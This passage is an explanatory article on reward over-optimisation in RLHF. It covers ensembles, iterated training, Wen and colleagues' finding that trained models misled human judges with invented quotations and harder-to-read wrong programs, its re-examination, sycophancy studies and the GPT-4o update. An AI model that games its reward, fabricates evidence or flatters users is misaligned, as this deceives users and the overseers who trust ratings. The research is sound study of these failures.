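Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a high score only when they agree. Suppose three models score the bad answer in Gans's example 0.64, 0.45 and 0.40, and the good answer 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58. If the policy's reward is the lowest of the three scores, the good answer gets 0.58 and the bad one gets 0.40. This works only if the models make different mistakes, because when all three overrate the same answer, the lowest score is also too high.

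*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this rule and a similar one that deducts points for disagreement, again with a gold reward model. In best-of-n sampling, neither rule produced visible over-optimisation, but averaging the scores did when a quarter of the labels were noisy. With PPO, both rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. The final gold score was always at least as high as with a single reward model. These results are encouraging, but the main ones come from reward models with only 44 million parameters. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the computing resources the method needs by giving one 1.3-billion-parameter model three separate output layers, which worked about as well as three full models.

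Fresh ratings address the cause more directly, because people judge the kinds of answers the policy has started to give. Anthropic did this in 2022 when it retrained its models roughly every week. Gao and colleagues calculate from their curve that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should raise the final gold score by:

b · d · log k

Two rounds would add 0.69 times b·d and four rounds 1.39 times, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The calculation assumes a and b stay the same from round to round, and it can't hold for very large k.

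*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later ran such rounds in a simulation with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation decreased as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained. Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it left less room for improvement. In both studies the gold model provided the new labels, whereas real raters would repeat their shared errors in every round.

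The last remedy is to train against a whole set of rewards that the true one might plausibly be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the developer knows roughly how well the proxy correlates with quality on the starting model's answers. They then maximise the gain in quality under the worst reward that fits this correlation, c:

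guaranteed gain = c·m − √(1 − c²) · √( χ² − m² )

m is the policy's average proxy reward, rescaled so that the starting model has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The gain is in standard deviations of quality. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance from the starting model, which grows very quickly when a policy favours answers the starting model rarely gives. For a policy that always gives the same answer, it is 1/π₀ − 1, where π₀ is the starting model's probability of giving that answer.

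In Gans's example, c is 0.88. Always giving the good answer has a χ² of 1.04 and a guaranteed average quality of 0.85, compared with 49 and 0.40 for always giving the bad answer. The 0.40 happens to equal the bad answer's actual quality. The method therefore ranks the good answer higher, although its proxy reward is lower. The developer's guess about c needn't be precise, because any value below about 0.999 gives the same ranking.

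Liu and colleagues tested the method in four simulated settings, including traffic control, and in a small RLHF experiment where a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true one. Their policies did better than those from an earlier method on the worst plausible reward, which they were trained to improve, but were only competitive with them on the true reward. In the RLHF experiment, an ensemble of reward models raised the true reward only slightly above the starting policy's and did worse than the new method in the worst case.

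## Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Padding and goblins are easy to spot once someone looks for them. Over-optimisation would be much harder to notice if the policy learned to write wrong answers that people accept as right. The argument that RLHF encourages this has three premises:

1. Raters approve some wrong answers.
2. The reward model learns to give high scores to what those answers have in common, such as a confident tone or a quoted statistic.
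3. The policy can gain more reward by making its answers seem right than by making them right.

If all of this holds, training should raise the share of the policy's wrong answers that people approve. This also assumes that the tricks the policy learns for earning reward work on people. The reward comes from the reward model, so the policy could learn tricks that work on the model but look absurd to a person.

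The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people approve, can also rise without any answer becoming more convincing. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and 20 of those errors are hard to spot. If people approve only those 20, the rate is 40%. If training then corrects 25 of the obvious errors and changes nothing else, the rate rises to 80%, because people still approve the same 20 wrong answers out of the remaining 25. A fair test therefore has to compare wrong answers to the same questions before and after training.

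### Raters and reward models that accept falsehoods

Raters approve some wrong answers, since crowdworkers often miss factual errors even when looking for them. Reward models also learn raters' habits, such as preferring longer answers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested people and a reward model on common misconceptions. For each of 266 misconceptions, they had a model write 4,096 persuasive answers that agreed with it, then kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

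Crowdworkers then chose between the persuasive falsehood and a correction that explained the mistake. They had no internet access, and five people judged each pair. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 behaved similarly. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the falsehood, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, the falsehood scored higher 95% of the time. That figure probably reflects a bias toward detail as well as agreement, because the bare correction contained little detail.

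These falsehoods were unusually persuasive because the researchers had asked for persuasive ones and then picked the best. The experiment shows that a reward model can prefer a convincing falsehood, but not that ordinary training leads a policy to write one. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among answers from a model instructed to agree with the user, the chosen answers were more truthful than unselected ones. For the hardest misconceptions, though, about 75% of the chosen answers still agreed with the user, compared with about 25% of those chosen by a judge that always preferred truthful answers.

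### An experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained language models without asking them to deceive and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The team trained it with PPO against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other, a general reward model, on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots.

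The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model. The team had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so it imitated how people check programs. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one judge and another. Full correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

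Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers in the reading task, and 10 students with Python experience judged programs in the programming task. They had three minutes per reading question and ten minutes per program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They could consult the passage in the reading task and run the programs on their own tests in the programming task. The team sampled 250 questions for each task and did not tell the judges which answers came from the trained model.

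| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from the removal of obvious errors. In the first row, the judges were wrong more than half the time after training.

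The judges' explanations suggest how the answers misled them. Both models often invented evidence, but the trained model's evidence was more relevant and its arguments were more consistent. Some of the starting model's evidence was irrelevant, and some of its arguments switched sides halfway through. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of figures. The judge wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

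After training, wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. They also had fewer of the mistakes that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One wrong program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout let the judge find the mistake.

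Wen and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not trying less hard. Between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

The team also trained policies on correctness instead of approval. Correctness improved, and wrong answers misled the judges far less often than after training on the flawed rewards. On the reading task, the arguments became generally unconvincing because the reward did not depend on them. This comparison is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

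### The missing story

In 2026, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll published a re-examination of this work in ICLR Blogposts, titled *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had meant to build on the experiment, but noticed that policies they trained with its code gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the reading questions. The original team's model had answered B 88.5% of the time even before reinforcement learning.

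The cause was in the code, which cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, before passing it to the policy. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and classified 86% to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only a question, two options and an argument, so they could not check the argument against the story.

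Chandna, Fluri and Carroll first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

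The re-examination also tested the new model and prompting with the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full story. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text alone cannot explain the decline in the original setup. This counts against the re-examination's summary, which attributes the decline entirely to the missing text. The re-examination also defines reward hacking as requiring correctness to fall, while the original paper's main claim was that approval rose and correctness stayed flat. A policy whose accuracy stays near chance while its reward rises could still have become more persuasive.

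The re-examination covers only one of the three settings and includes no human judges, so it does not show how often people would approve the new policy's wrong answers. It also does not directly test the setting with the largest increase, from 41.0% to 65.1%. The reward model in that setting lacked the story too, so the same objection probably applies. In programming, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. The critics doubt that this accounts for most of the programming result.

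The original team replied that leaving out the text was part of the design. They said that many developers shorten long inputs to save computing power, and that a reward model without the story represents a rater who has no time to check a long document. The argument has some merit, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read and the judges had three. But the judges could at least search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The paper also doesn't mention the missing text and presents the training as standard practice, so a reader would not have guessed that the policy was producing arguments about stories that were mostly missing from its input.

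### When being right pays better

The re-examination challenges the premise that seeming right is rewarded more than being right, by showing that this depends on what information the policy and the reward model have access to. It does not undermine the claims about raters and reward models.

Suppose a policy answers a share c of questions correctly, and the reward model approves a share h of its right answers and f of its wrong ones. The approval rate is:

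approval = c·h + (1 − c)·f

The policy can raise this by being right more often, which increases c, or by making its errors more convincing, which increases f. For a policy that starts at 50% accuracy, the table compares the gain from reaching 72% accuracy with the gain from a 25-percentage-point increase in the share of its wrong answers that are approved.

| Reward model | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Gain from better accuracy | Gain from more convincing errors |
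|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot check the answer | 55% | 55% | 0 points | 12.5 points |
| Checks it poorly | 70% | 40% | 6.6 points | 12.5 points |
| Checks it well | 90% | 10% | 17.6 points | 12.5 points |

If the reward model can't check the answer, the policy can raise its reward only by being more persuasive. This resembles the original reading experiment. In the second row, the reward model has useful information, but persuasion still raises the reward more than accuracy does. Accuracy is the better strategy only if the reward model is a good checker and the policy can become more accurate. A policy that lacks the relevant page, or faces problems beyond its ability, can only make its arguments more persuasive.

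That makes Wen and colleagues' result more relevant to some uses than to others. A developer who trains a model to summarise a document will normally give the document to both models. But even without a bug, the policy may not know the answer to an obscure legal question, and the rater may be unable to check what it writes. It is still unknown how often these conditions occur in ordinary training, since neither study measured it.

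### Agreeing with the user

Wrong answers that raters approve may tend to agree with the user. Sycophancy means telling users what they seem to want to hear instead of what is correct. It is related to persuasive error but easier to produce, because the user already believes the claim.

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

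"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tests whether human ratings encourage models to agree with users. GPT-4 described 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or assertive each answer was. A regression then used these features to predict which answer the crowdworker had preferred. It was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

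Training on these preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so ratings cannot be the only cause.

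Agreement is often appropriate, as when a user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how far each answer in three sets of human preferences agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

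| Source of the preferences | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and some of it is a preference for answers that rightly confirm a correct claim. This weakens the claim that people simply reward flattery. Among these categories, though, Chatbot Arena's visitors favoured agreement most where it was least justified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these data, so they measured the preference but not its effect on a policy. They point out that even rewarding justified agreement might teach a policy to agree in general.

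### How a small preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when training increases agreement with false claims. They assume that training finds the exact optimum of the RLHF objective. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false claim and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used for the objective earlier, where β is the weight of the KL penalty, the change in the policy's rate of agreement is:

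Cov( A, exp(r/β) ) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's answers to the prompt. Z is the average of exp(r/β), which is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether training increases or decreases sycophancy. Training increases it exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(r/β) than the others. The exponential gives extra weight to the highest rewards.

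The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β)/Z. Its average of A is therefore the starting model's average of A·exp(r/β), divided by Z. Subtracting the starting model's average of A leaves the covariance of A and exp(r/β), divided by Z.

A small preference for agreement can have a large effect. In Anthropic's data, crowdworkers chose the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time. If agreement alone caused that preference, a Bradley–Terry reward model would score agreeing answers about 0.35 higher. The next table shows the effect if this were the only difference in reward between answers to a prompt with a false claim.

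| Starting rate of agreement | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 33% | 89% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 25% |

With a weak penalty, a slight preference in the ratings can dominate the policy. Starting from a model that seldom defers to the user protects against this, as the second row shows, because training has little agreement to amplify. Real rewards also depend on many other features, including truthfulness, which may outweigh agreement.

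When β is large, training shifts the model toward whichever type of answer, agreeing or correcting, has the higher average reward. At smaller values, rare high scores can reverse that shift. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 3. If half of the starting model's answers agree, training with a β of 2 raises agreement to 55%, because corrections average only 0.3. With a β of 0.2, the best policy almost never agrees, because it nearly always gives the corrections that score 3.

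Shapira and colleagues also trace the difference in average reward back to the ratings. With unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model, the difference equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers each win 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.1, so the reward model favours correction on average.

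The team tested how often real reward models favour agreement by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a large set of prompts, most of which included a user's mistaken belief or challenge. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, gave agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest, as the theory predicts.

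The share is less certain than the direction. The team used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, so they may also differ in tone or length. A few prompts have no factual answer, such as one where the user suggests the model's favourite colour is blue. Correction was favoured on most prompts, so these results do not suggest that optimisation increases sycophancy everywhere.

### Paid raters, users and the GPT-4o update

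A thumbs-up from a paid rater can mean something different from a thumbs-up from a user. A developer can train paid raters, tell them to check facts, and compare their work with experts' work. Users typically rate an answer to their own question, often about something they care about, and nobody has asked them to verify it. They also choose whether to respond at all. But users know what they wanted, which a paid rater has to guess.

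Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings produce more sycophancy when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they may believe the mistakes in those prompts. The data from Chatbot Arena seem to fit this, but comparing them with the data from Anthropic's crowdworkers does not test the conjecture, since the crowdworkers also rated replies to their own prompts.

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback.

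The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Changing the weights in a sum of rewards can reverse which behavior it favors. Suppose the main reward scores agreement 0.3 lower than correction, and the user reward scores it 0.5 higher. If the user reward has half the weight of the main one, agreement scores 0.05 lower overall. At 70% of the weight, agreement scores 0.05 higher, and training pushes the policy toward it.

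OpenAI called this its early assessment and has not published an experiment that separates the effects of the changes. It says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. In a later test of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question, which requires no further training, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average.

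OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem largely because they also relied on approval. Users in a small trial liked the new model, and it did well on automatic tests, but these did not measure sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in any test that measures approval, so OpenAI could not tell from the trial whether the answers had become better or just more pleasant.

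The episode is strong evidence that a reward based on user feedback can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. It is weaker evidence about paid raters, and OpenAI published no figures on whether users believed more false answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice, and their doubts concern only standard training on annotators' ratings. The setting they reran doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its reward model was trained on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena.

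### Correcting the reward

One remedy is to subtract a penalty when an answer endorses a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt:

penalty = β · log( m₁ / m₀ ), or zero if this is negative

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average over its other answers. If agreeing answers always score 0.35 higher, the penalty is 0.35. With this penalty, the policy agrees as often as the starting model did, 20% of the time in the example above, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the policy ordinary training would produce. Removing the starting model's existing sycophancy would take a larger penalty.

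The team has not tested this penalty, which needs a detector that can tell when an answer endorses a false claim. Suppose a quarter of the agreeing answers only imply their endorsement and the detector misses them. With a β of 0.1, training would still raise agreement from 20% to 69%, but almost all of it would be implied, replacing open flattery with a kind that is harder to find.

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity. Subtracting the probe's output from the reward reduced sycophancy in several open models. This suggests that a penalty can work, although a policy trained for longer might learn to be sycophantic in ways the probe doesn't detect.

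An easier correction is to change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a request for truthful answers and the assistant's acknowledgement, then had the Claude 2 reward model score it. Answers chosen this way were consistently less sycophantic than those chosen without the added text. The reward model had evidently learned something about truthfulness that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect. But on the misconceptions, even this method did much worse than a judge that always preferred the truth.

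Replacing human ratings with a model's judgements can reproduce the same fault if the model's instructions reward agreement over accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 values they had chosen as likely to encourage agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with rubrics that emphasised each value and with rubrics that emphasised its opposite.

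After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was higher with the emphasised version for all 20 values, averaging 39.9% against 36.9%. The gap was small but had grown throughout training. For 20 values picked at random, emphasis increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A developer who writes a rubric for kindness should therefore check whether it penalises disagreement.

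### Helping raters find errors

Better tools for raters would address the cause more directly, by lowering the share of wrong answers that raters approve. Wen and colleagues list four ways a language model could help: splitting a task into parts, writing test cases, criticising an answer, and debating another model in front of the rater. They note that most studies of such tools have not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matter here.

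In the programming experiment, judges could run any test they liked, but they mostly wrote simple ones, and the policy's reward had also come from simple tests. One wrong program passed every test its judge wrote, but it would have passed three tests drawn at random from the full set only about 2% of the time. A tool that suggested harder and more varied inputs would probably have exposed the program as wrong, while more simple tests would have added little.

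The same reasoning applies to prose. A tool that finds the original passage for each quotation would have caught the invented statistics about academic publishing, but not the genuine quotations that the policy also took out of context to defend wrong answers. A tool that gives its own verdict can also mislead raters. In the earlier *Human-AI Complementarity* experiments, raters did worse with a wrong verdict from the model than with no help. If a developer trains the policy on ratings made with such a tool, the policy may also learn which errors the tool misses.

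Detecting misleading answers without people has also proved difficult. An earlier probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code when it saw a trigger. When Wen and colleagues adapted the probe to programs from their own policy, it did little better than guessing. The sleeper agent had learned a separate mode for writing bad code, which may leave a clear trace in its internal activity. A policy that has only learned what passes a quick check may have no such mode and may process right and wrong answers in much the same way.
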